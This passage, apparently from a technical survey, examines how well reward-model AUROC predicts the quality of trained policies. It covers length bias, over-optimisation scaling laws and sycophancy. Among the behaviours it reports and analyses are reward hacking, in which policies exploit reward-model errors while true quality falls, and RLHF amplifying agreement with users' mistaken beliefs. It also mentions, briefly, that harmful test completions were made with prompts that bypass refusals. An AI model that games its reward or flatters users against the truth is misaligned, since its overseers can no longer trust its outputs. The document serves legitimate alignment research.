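| Hard | simpler than the wrong one | 0% |

Because each group has three comparisons, the style-only scorer averages 50%, as it should. The gap between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style influences a real reward model.

Edited text may look unnatural, which evaluators can avoid by selecting existing responses. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from real votes in which style conflicts with the preferred choice. Its labels record preferences, so an evaluator interested in correctness would have to select conflicting pairs from graded completions instead.

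Developers also train on edited responses. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs that separate content from verbosity and add them to the training data. A reward model trained this way needs to be tested on kinds of edit that it wasn't trained on. Wu and colleagues trained a model to give paraphrases similar scores, then tested it on the other edits as well. On code and mathematics, the full set of edits lowered its accuracy by an average of 15.8 points, compared with 20.7 for a model with standard training. Its accuracy on the original pairs was 1.7 points lower than the standard model's.

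### One generating model at a time

Reporting results separately for each language model prevents a reward model from scoring higher by recognising which one wrote a completion. PPE already prevents this within each prompt, because one language model writes all 32 completions, but its separate results also show that the relationship between length and correctness varies by language model. Averaged over the five tests, the length rule has an AUROC of 0.515 on completions by Gemma-2-9b-it and 0.433 on those by Claude-3-Haiku. Of the 13 trained reward models, 12 also have a lower AUROC on Claude-3-Haiku's completions. The exception is OffsetBias, which rises from 0.628 to 0.650. This pattern is consistent with many of the other 12 favouring length, though the two language models' answers also differ in other ways.

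Pooling responses from different models can also hide a stand-in for correctness, such as length. In *HalluCXR*, length predicts invented findings with an AUROC of 0.782 when all models are pooled, but 0.908 for InternVL2 alone. Models differ in how long their responses usually are, so a long response for one may be short for another. The AUROC also varies with the type of question, and was 0.449 on narrow questions with short answers.

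### When a stand-in is fair evidence

If long solutions are wrong more often, a system that sends doubtful answers to a person for checking has good reason to use length to decide which answers to send. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* defends its length baseline similarly, arguing that length tracks difficulty in competition mathematics. This defence is reasonable as long as the language model and the kind of prompt stay the same. But the paper also calls length the least portable signal it measured, and on multiple-choice questions length had an AUROC of only 0.521 to 0.798.

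The defence also requires that nothing optimises against the score, and best-of-N selection already does so mildly. On completions by Llama-3-8B, PPE's length rule has an average AUROC of 0.487, which is close to chance. Yet when the rule picks from 32 completions, its choice is correct only 31.7% of the time, compared with 44.8% at the best sample size. The longest completions are evidently much worse than the merely long ones. Training optimises harder, because a policy can learn to produce the stand-in. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer outputs accounted for much of the improvement in reward.

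Correcting for one stand-in may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, each carrying some information about quality, so correcting for one shifts optimization pressure to the others. On new data, a correction can also strengthen the bias it was meant to reduce. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an adjustment for length raised one reward model's rank correlation between score and length from 0.369 to 0.441 on RewardBench 2. After correcting for one feature, an evaluator should therefore retest all of them on prompts that were not used to fit the correction.

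## Using the reward model to train a policy

A developer can also use a reward model to train the language model that writes the completions, which is called the policy. Training changes the policy's weights so that it writes high-scoring completions more often. In published experiments, reward models with higher AUROCs have tended to produce better policies, but reward models with almost the same AUROC have produced clearly different ones. A policy's true quality can also fall while its reward keeps rising.

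### Nine reward models, nine policies

Frick and colleagues tested the link by training nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The original model generated 16 completions for each of 8,000 prompts. The completion that the reward model scored highest became the preferred one in a training pair, and a completion at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. Of the prompts, 500 came from MMLU-Pro, 500 from MATH, and 7,000 from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

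The copies were trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred completion more probable relative to the rejected one, using the model before DPO as the reference. The reward model is not used again after it has chosen the pairs. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine copies and three unaltered Llama models. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those votes gave the Arena Scores below.

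| Reward model used for training | Mean AUROC over five tests | Agreement with human votes | Arena Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.682 | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.615 | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.602 | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.619 | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.599 | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *None (untrained model)* | | | 1178 |
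| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.602 | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.547 | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.620 | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.605 | 59.3% | 1172 |

The best copy scored 44 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning about 56% of votes between the two. Four copies scored 2 to 6 points below the untrained model. The 95% intervals extend about 10 points either side of each score, so these four may be no worse than the untrained model, but training did not measurably improve them.

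Among the measures based on correctness, Frick and colleagues found that AUROC and accuracy on same-prompt pairs tracked the votes best, ahead of the measures taken from best-of-K curves. The correlation between mean AUROC and Arena Score in the table is 0.63, but with only nine points, its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.91. The correlation falls to 0.13 without the reward models with the highest and lowest AUROCs, Athene-RM-70B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

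The other seven have AUROCs between 0.599 and 0.620, which is a narrow range for ranking models. InternLM2-20B's AUROC is only 0.005 higher than Athene-RM-8B's, yet the policy trained with Athene scored 36 points higher, and the two policies' intervals don't overlap. So the experiment gives some support to using AUROC to tell a strong reward model from a weak one, but almost none to using it to choose between similar ones.

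Agreement with human votes had a higher correlation, 0.71, or 0.44 without the same two reward models. This is expected, because the outcome was also based on human votes from the same website. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena Scores for length and Markdown formatting, the correlations for agreement with votes fell slightly and those for the correctness measures didn't change. They did not measure how often the trained policies were correct, so their experiment can't show how well AUROC predicts a policy's correctness.

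### A mathematics policy

Nath and colleagues did measure correctness. They trained their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using either the standard reward model or the Q-Function model. In PPO, the policy writes new completions throughout training, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes completions that score better than expected more probable. The reward model must therefore score completions from a policy that keeps changing. Each trained policy's accuracy below is an average over four runs.

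| Test | AUROC gain from Q-Function training | Untrained policy correct | Trained with standard model | Trained with Q-Function model | Policy gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.047 | 75.9% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 1.2 |
| MATH | 0.090 | 43.6% | 43.4% | 45.1% | 1.7 |
| algebra222 | 0.029 | 65.6% | 65.8% | 70.9% | 5.1 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.013 | 60.1% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 1.6 |
| ASDiv | 0.025 | 77.7% | 77.4% | 79.5% | 2.1 |
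| MAWPS | 0.044 | 93.5% | 91.6% | 93.6% | 2.0 |
| SVAMP | 0.080 | 79.6% | 78.5% | 81.2% | 2.7 |

The reward model with the higher AUROC produced the better policy on all seven tests. On GSM8K and MATH, the gaps are much larger than the variation between PPO runs, although each comparison uses only one trained reward model of each kind.

The size of the AUROC gain, however, poorly predicts the size of the policy gain, with a correlation of −0.15 across the seven tests. The largest policy gain was 5.1 points on algebra222, where AUROC rose by only 0.029, though that gain is about 11 problems. The policy trained with the standard reward model also did slightly worse than the untrained policy on four tests, including ASDiv, where that reward model's AUROC was 0.829. The untrained policy's scores come from the earlier evaluation by Toshniwal and colleagues, so differences of a few tenths of a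 point may reflect the evaluation rather than the training.

Nath and colleagues suggest that the policy gains were modest partly because the reward models were trained on solutions written by Mixtral-8x7B but later scored solutions from a different language model.

They also ran PPO for five episodes instead of one to see whether the policy would learn to game the reward, and it didn't appear to. Between the first and fifth episodes, accuracy with the Q-Function model rose from 45.9% to 46.5% on MATH and from 80.2% to 81.1% on GSM8K. With the standard model, it rose from 43.6% to 45.2% on MATH and from 79.7% to 80.5% on GSM8K. After five episodes, the standard model's policy had passed the Q-Function policy's first-episode accuracy on GSM8K and nearly reached it on MATH, so part of the Q-Function model's advantage was that its policy reached a given accuracy in fewer episodes.

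This is weak evidence that the reward models are safe to optimise harder. Each reward model was used in only one training run, and the settings restrained the policy. The learning rate was low, which Nath and colleagues offer as a reason why gaming didn't occur. A penalty also discouraged the policy from moving away from its starting point, and an extra loss kept training it on correct solutions. The tests checked only final answers, so they would have missed a policy that learned to pad its reasoning.

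### Why the size of a score difference matters

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, which is all that AUROC measures. Most training methods use the scores themselves.

A common training objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a coefficient $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, which averages, over the completions the trained policy writes, the logarithm of how much more probable they are than they were at the start. The policy that maximises this objective is

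$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Each completion's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A smaller $\lambda$ means harder training, so call $b = 1/\lambda$ the training pressure. If $p$ is the probability of a correct completion to a prompt, differentiating gives

$$\frac{dp}{db} = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{correct}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

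where the bars are average scores among the policy's current correct and wrong completions. This closely resembles the gain from picking the better of two completions, which was $p(1-p)(2A-1)$. The AUROC term has been replaced by a difference in average score, and one wrong completion with an enormous score can reverse the sign of that difference while hardly affecting AUROC.

The invented reward model from the discussion of best-of-N has an AUROC of 0.98 because its only mistake is to overrate 2% of wrong completions. In this example, it gives correct completions a score of 1, the overrated ones 2 and the other wrong ones 0, and the starting policy is again right half the time. The table shows what happens as the training pressure rises. The last column repeats the calculation with the overrated completions scoring 1.1 instead of 2, which leaves the ranking of completions, and so the starting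 AUROC, unchanged.

| Training pressure | Average reward | Completions correct | AUROC on the policy's current completions | Completions correct if the overrated ones score 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 50% | 0.98 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 71% | 0.87 | 72% |
| 2 | 1.01 | 78% | 0.47 | 86% |
| 4 | 1.51 | 47% | 0.02 | 95% |
| 6 | 1.89 | 11% | 0.00 | 96% |

Best-of-N would give identical results with these two reward models, but training gives 11% correct with one and 96% with the other. In the 11% run, the reward increases with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong.

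The problem is also hard to see from the average error before training starts. If a correct completion deserves 1 and a wrong one 0, the first reward model's average error on the starting policy's completions is 0.02, because it overrates only 1% of them. At a pressure of 6, it overrates 89% of completions and the average error is 1.78. Fluri and colleagues studied the general problem that low training error does not guarantee low regret, the true reward lost by optimising a learned reward instead of the true one.

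### How much of a reward gain is real

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from the same base, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it, giving 90 pairings. For each pairing, they compared the proxy's accuracy on preference pairs with the share of the possible improvement in true reward that a policy achieved by optimising the proxy. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO, but policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy varied a lot in quality. Calibration error predicted policy quality much less well, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06 respectively.

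A simple model explains why some shortfall is unavoidable. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$. Then on average a fraction

$$f = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of any rise in the score is a rise in true quality, and the accuracy on random pairs works out as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt f$. An accuracy of 0.75 means that half of each gain in reward is real, and an accuracy of 0.90 means that about 90% is. True quality lags behind the reward under this model, but it never falls.

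In the experiments, true quality sometimes fell as best-of-N selection became harder. It hardly dropped when one of the ten reward models was treated as the truth, whichever copy did the selecting, but with another as the truth it declined for nearly all of the copies, even though the accuracies were similar. That decline requires errors that become more common among the highest scores, like the overrated completions in the table, and can't come from errors that are independent of everything else.

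Wen and colleagues also found that which test pairs are most informative depends on how the reward model is used. Accuracy predicted best-of-N outcomes best when the better completion was middling and the worse one was poor. It predicted PPO outcomes best when the better completion ranked high and the worse one was middling, since a policy soon stops writing poor completions during training. A high AUROC on a test set full of obvious mistakes may therefore predict little about how well the reward model works in the later stages of training.

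### Over-optimisation and distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the rise and fall of true quality follows a regular curve. They used a "gold" reward model in place of true quality and optimised against a separate "proxy". For reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes PPO, the gain in gold reward fits

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

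where KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back to zero at $e$ times that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.4, the peak would be at a distance of 4.5, or a KL of 20, with a gain of 1.8. By a distance of 10 the gain would have shrunk to 0.8.

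An AUROC measured on the untrained policy's completions describes the start of this curve. The position of the peak depends on how the reward model scores completions that the untrained policy rarely writes. Best-of-N sampling doesn't move very far from the untrained policy either. Its KL divergence from that policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 2.5 nats for 32 completions, and reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion completions.

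KL distance alone doesn't determine how over-optimised a policy is, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation and over-optimisation. In their experiments, a KL penalty could limit how far a policy moved, but it gave no measurable improvement in gold reward at a given distance. Larger policies gained less from training against a reward model, and their gold reward peaked at about the same distance as that of smaller ones.

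DPO can also lead to over-optimisation, although the policy never queries a reward model during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of gold reward. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Frick and colleagues trained each of their nine policies with one DPO setting, so each Arena Score is a single point on such a curve. Stronger or weaker training might have changed the order of the reward models.

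*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a new law with a theoretical derivation. Its proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the paper's experiments, both for best-of-N and for policy tilting, which reweights completions by their scores. As in the earlier work, the true quality was another model's score. None of these laws gives the AUROC a reward model needs for its peak to lie beyond a given distance.

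### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model with no ranking errors can be a poor choice. If it gives nearly equal scores to the completions the policy usually writes, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

The reason is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number, a logit, for each completion. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit of completion $y$ is

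$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy writes one correct and one wrong completion with equal probability. Scores of 1 and 0 give gradients of 0.25 and −0.25. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.005 and −0.005. The AUROC is 1 in both cases, but learning starts 50 times more slowly in the second. In general the length of this gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's completions.

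For ordinary language models, Razin and colleagues prove that as the reward variance falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

Multiplying every score by 50 would fix the two-completion example, and training software often rescales rewards anyway. But a single multiplier can't help much when the large score differences are on other prompts, or between completions that the policy rarely generates.

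To test this, the researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own completions and completions from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the scores of the reward model that served as the truth, without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows four of the six models.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback completions |
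|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's completions only | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They then used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, by policy gradient. True reward rose significantly more slowly with the squeezed model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's completions. An average of variance and accuracy, measured on both kinds of completion, had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because there were only six reward models and one had been built to be accurate and uninformative.

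A second experiment showed that high reward variance alone doesn't make a reward model better for training. RM-Gemma-2B, an inaccurate public reward model, had the highest reward variance with every starting policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not in true reward. Low variance is a disadvantage because it slows improvement. In longer runs, true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and could fall.

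### Completions the test didn't contain

Of the five trained reward models, the one trained on UltraFeedback alone scores highest on UltraFeedback completions, at 0.762, but lowest on the policy's own completions, at 0.587. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern of scores were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes.

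The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models and found that no reward model gave the highest true reward for every policy. A leaderboard with one AUROC per reward model can't show this dependence.

Wen and colleagues' results seem to suggest otherwise. They built each test set from one language model's completions, and using the model that was about to be trained did not consistently improve the prediction. Compared with the original mixed test set, the rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The PPE results seem similar. With only completions by Llama-3-8B, the closest relative of the model that Frick and colleagues trained, the correlation between AUROC and Arena Score drops from 0.63 to 0.41, though nine reward models are too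 few to give that drop much weight.

The difference probably comes from the reward models. Wen and colleagues made theirs worse by flipping labels at random, which should lower accuracy everywhere, so almost any test set could rank them. Razin and colleagues trained theirs on different kinds of text, which made each one accurate in a different place. Public reward models also differ in their training data, so they are more like Razin and colleagues' models. Testing on the policy's own completions is safer, but even that covers only the policy before training.

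Training also usually keeps prompts whose completions are all correct or all wrong, which within-prompt AUROC leaves out. The reward model still scores some of these completions higher than others, and the policy learns from the difference. If a policy already solves most of its training problems every time, much of what it learns may come from how the reward model scores length or formatting, which the AUROC did not measure.

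### Measuring AUROC during training

An evaluator can follow the reward model through training by repeating the test on each saved version of the policy, called a checkpoint:

1. Before training, set aside prompts with answer keys that the policy will not train on.
2. At each checkpoint, sample new completions to those prompts with the same settings as in training.
3. Grade the new completions and score them with the reward model that is training the policy.
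4. Record the average reward, the share correct, the within-prompt AUROC, and the average score of correct completions minus that of wrong ones, computed within each prompt.

Sampling 32 completions for each of 200 prompts at each of five checkpoints produces 32,000 completions. Frick and colleagues generated 128,000 just to build their training pairs.

If the average reward rises while the share of correct completions falls, the policy is over-optimising. A falling AUROC can give earlier warning. In the invented example, it had dropped from 0.98 to 0.87 at a pressure of 1, when the share of correct completions was still rising. But a low AUROC alone doesn't justify stopping. If the overrated completions scored 1.1, the AUROC at a pressure of 4 would be 0.38, yet 95% of completions would be correct and that share would still be growing. The difference in average scores is more informative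 in this case, because correct completions would still average 1 and wrong ones 0.69.

AUROC can also fall because, as the policy improves, only harder prompts and more convincing mistakes remain in the within-prompt average. Two controls help distinguish this from exploitation. The first compares checkpoints only on prompts that have both correct and wrong completions at every checkpoint. The second scores the same completions with another reward model not used in the training. If the second model's AUROC stays steady while the first's falls, the policy has probably learned to exploit the first model. If both fall, the more likely cause is completions that are harder to judge, although two reward models trained on similar data may share a weakness.

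When the evidence suggests that the policy is exploiting the reward model, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, or add the newly graded completions to the reward model's training data and continue. Nath and colleagues recommend alternating between training the policy and training the reward model. Razin and colleagues found that training a reward model on the policy's own completions, instead of UltraFeedback's, raised its accuracy on the policy's completions from 0.587 to 0.660 and doubled the reward variance, which suggests that alternating would help.

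An average over domains can hide a reward model's weakness in one of them. Frick and colleagues scored reward models on six categories of human votes, put the scores on a common scale, and found that a model's lowest category scores predicted Arena Scores better than its average did. With accuracy as the measure, the correlation between the lowest scores and Arena Scores reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any domain during training.

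The same rule doesn't work on PPE's correctness tests. A reward model's lowest AUROC among the five tests has a correlation of 0.33 with Arena Score, compared with 0.63 for its mean AUROC. InternLM2-7B-Reward is the main exception to the rule, because its AUROC on the Python problems of MBPP-Plus is only 0.464, yet the policy trained with it came third in the votes. Reporting the worst domain is useful mainly as a warning about particular training runs, since a developer who planned to train on Python problems would want to know about the 0.464 even if the average were high.

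## Alignment goals that correctness labels do not cover

Developers also want a language model to be honest, refuse harmful requests, stay within its instructions and disagree with users who are wrong. Correctness labels usually don't cover any of this, so a reward model can have a high AUROC on mathematics problems and still give higher scores to completions that are flattering, misleading or harmful.

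### A wrong suggestion from the user

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. For each reward model, it kept only the questions on which the right answer scored higher than every wrong one, so the within-prompt AUROC on those questions was 1. It then added a wrong answer to the user's message as a suggestion. The reward models favoured agreeing with the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time.

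Three of the five also appear in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with six domains. In most domains, including mathematics and safety, a reward model has to pick the one good completion out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Safety | Agrees with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 96.7% | 31% |
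| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 77.0% | 94.0% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 61.7% | 89.6% | 58% |

The third model gets nearly 90% on safety, yet it sides with a mistaken user more often than not, on questions it can answer.

Correctness labels also don't measure how confidently a completion states its answer. Suppose a right answer scores 3 when stated plainly and 2 when it begins "I'm not entirely sure", while a wrong answer scores 1 when stated plainly and 0 with the same hedge. The AUROC is 1, but the reward model prefers a confident mistake to a hedged one. All five reward models in *One Bias After Another* had this preference. Removing one direction from their internal representations reduced it. The same method failed on sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

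Selecting for high scores can make sycophancy worse. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief or challenge to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 completions that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing completions had the higher average score. When they ran best-of-N on ordinary samples, sycophancy rose with N on those questions and fell on the others.

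However, reward models may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open language models, using three tests. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models learned from preferences by DPO or a similar method, so these results don't directly test training against a reward model.

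Two of those language models had a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for passing an automatic check. Rewarding correctness evidently didn't remove sycophancy, which rose in five of the six comparisons, though by no more than 1.5 points in three of them. The largest rise, from 81.8% to 93.5%, was for OLMo 3 on questions of opinion.

### Whether mathematics and safety scores go together

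Malik and colleagues list the scores of 21 leading models, six of which are language models acting as judges. The correlation between mathematics and safety scores is 0.41 among the other 15 (95% interval about −0.13 to 0.76) and −0.22 among all 21. The researchers also trained their own reward models and published the best one for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data. Among those 18, the correlation is −0.36 (interval about −0.71 to 0.13).

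None of these correlations is clearly different from zero. All 21 leading models score between 88% and 97% on safety, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, so a wider set of reward models might show a stronger correlation. But someone choosing among good reward models can't rely on a mathematics score to find a safe one.

A possible reason is that, in the models Malik and colleagues trained, mathematics scores depended mostly on the base model, while one of the two training datasets was particularly helpful for safety. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct got 71.6% on mathematics and 79.8% on safety. One built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, with the same training data, got 57.9% and 89.8%. Choosing the one with the higher mathematics score would therefore mean accepting a safety score 10 points lower.

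A reward model can also be much worse at judging whether a response follows instructions than at judging correctness or safety. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 70.0% on mathematics and 95.8% on safety, but only 37.2% on instructions such as answering without the letter "u".

Correctness scores are somewhat related to general human preference. Across the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues used to train policies, the correlation between mean AUROC and agreement with human votes is 0.81, but it falls to about zero when the best and worst models are excluded. A low AUROC may therefore indicate that a reward model is poor overall, but human votes for the better answer do not test honesty or harmlessness.

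### When the data only say which answer is better

AUROC requires each completion to belong to one of two groups. Most data about helpfulness and harmlessness instead record which of two completions a person preferred, and both completions may be fine or both may be harmful.

If the preferred completions from all prompts are pooled into one group and the rejected ones into another, AUROC can fall below 1 even when the reward model orders every pair correctly. Suppose one prompt has two harmless completions, the preferred one scoring 5 and the rejected one 4. Another prompt has two harmful completions, the preferred one scoring 1 and the rejected one 0. The reward model orders both pairs correctly and scores the harmless completions above the harmful ones. The AUROC of preferred against rejected completions is only 0.75, because the preferred harmful completion scores below the rejected harmless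 one.

Researchers therefore report pairwise accuracy, which compares only the two completions in each pair. Nath and colleagues used AUROC for mathematics but pairwise accuracy for the Helpful-Harmless dataset. Their contrastive training raised pairwise accuracy on that dataset from 68.2% to 70.5%. The reward models trained with and without the contrastive method both started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, not from the mathematics model.

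The rise of 2.3 points doesn't show that the reward model recognises harm. If the harmful pair in the example scored 9 and 8 instead of 1 and 0, pairwise accuracy would still be 100%, even though both harmful completions would outscore the harmless ones. The figure also combines helpfulness and harmlessness, so the gain could have come mostly from one of them.

Disagreement among labelers limits the pairwise accuracy a reward model can reach. If three people in four would prefer the same completion in every pair, a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single person's label only 75% of the time, so an accuracy of 70.5% would be close to the best possible.

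People may also prefer responses for the wrong reasons. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers found that matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors of preference in the Helpful-Harmless data. A reward model could raise its accuracy on such data by learning to favor responses that agree with the user.

### Labelling each completion separately

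An evaluator can still compute AUROC without correctness labels by having raters mark each completion as acceptable or not, usually with a written rubric. Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o apply rubrics in their safety domain that define when a language model should comply, refuse or partly refuse, and then had people check its decisions. Each prompt has one acceptable completion and three unacceptable ones, which is enough to compute a within-prompt AUROC.

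Yes-or-no labels suit some goals better than others. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) suggests that a small error in mathematics can mean complete failure, while correctness in safety can be more a matter of degree. Raters will disagree about borderline safety completions, and the rule for settling those disagreements can change the AUROC.

Suppose raters unanimously accept 60 completions, unanimously reject 20, and disagree on the other 20. The reward model scores the 20 rejected completions lowest and can't distinguish the disputed ones from the accepted ones. If a completion counts as harmful only when every rater rejects it, the AUROC is 1. If one rejection is enough, the disputed completions also count as harmful and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Reporting both values shows how much the result depends on the labeling rule.

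Dropping the disputed completions would also give an AUROC of 1, but a deployed system would still have to deal with them. Malik and colleagues left out several contested categories, including subjective matters, to avoid imposing one view of how models should behave. This makes the labels more defensible, but a high safety score is then weak evidence of how a reward model handles contested requests.

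Some rubric rules identify the preferred completion more accurately than others. *ENCORE* (2025) used a language model to rate the Helpful-Harmless completions on ten safety rules. The more evenly a rule's ratings were spread over the scale, the less accurate the rule was, with a correlation of −0.94. The spread is in one model's ratings and does not measure disagreement among people, but the result is still a reason to test each rule against human judgements before combining the rules into one label.

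### When harm is rare

Suppose 1 completion in 1,000 is harmful, and a system flags every completion whose reward score falls below a threshold. The threshold catches 80% of the harmful completions and also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 completions:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged completions (1.6%) are harmful, so a reviewer would read about 63 to find one. Yet if the scores of harmful and harmless completions follow bell curves of equal width, this threshold corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96.

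Harmful completions are the group to detect here, so precision is the share of flagged completions that are harmful. It depends on how common harm is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{hR}{hR + (1-h)F},$$

where $h$ is the share of completions that are harmful, $R$ is recall (80% here) and $F$ is the false positive rate (5%). On a test set that was half harmful, the same threshold would have a precision of 94%. A precision measured on such a set has to be recalculated for the rate of harm expected in use.

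Precision is the metric to report when people will review the flagged completions and the rate of harm is roughly known, because precision determines their workload. Recall at a fixed low false positive rate is better when the rate of harm is unknown or likely to change, or when comparing reward models. A team that could tolerate 1,000 false alarms per million completions would set the false positive rate at about 0.1%. At that rate, the reward model with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch only about 27% of the harmful completions. The partial area under the ROC curve (pAUC) summarises the same part of the curve but is harder to convert into a workload.

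Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless completions would produce about ten false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. If 1 in 1,000 completions is harmful, an evaluator would have to label about 100,000 to find 100 harmful ones.

Researchers usually take the shortcut of producing harmful completions on purpose. Recent language models refused so reliably that Malik and colleagues had to use weaker models and system prompts designed to bypass refusals. Completions made this way may be easier to recognise than the harmful ones a good model occasionally writes. In the benchmark's factuality domain, reward models detected natural errors less reliably than errors a language model had made on instruction. Recall measured on deliberately harmful completions may therefore be too high.

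### Tasks whose answers people cannot check

For some tasks, such as judging a long research plan, nobody can reliably say whether the answer is right, so there are no trustworthy labels for computing AUROC. An evaluator can only measure the reward model on tasks that people can check and assume that the result carries over to the tasks they cannot.

Even the results on checkable tasks are a reason for caution. The Q-Function model's AUROC was lower on MATH than on GSM8K, whose problems are easier, although the model was trained on both kinds of problems.

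Researchers study the problem by treating hard tasks as if their answers couldn't be checked. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained reward models on easy mathematics problems and used them to score solutions to hard ones. The reward models didn't need answer keys for the hard problems, but the researchers had the keys and could use them to measure how well this worked.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports encouraging results, but for language models that answer questions rather than for reward models. Training on easy data produced 70% to 100% of the improvement from training on hard data. For example, if a model scored 40% without training and 60% after training on hard data, it would score between 54% and 60% after training on easy data. The benefit may shrink if the difficulty gap is large enough, and the models may have seen some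 of the hard questions before.

*Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models on 69 changes between training and test data. The models performed well even under some extreme changes. But specially written examples showed that they often scored completions by how closely they resembled ordinary internet writing, rather than by whether they followed the instruction. Some models failed when the prompt offered $100 for a wrong answer. Ordinary tests would have missed this because completions that follow the instruction usually also sound right.

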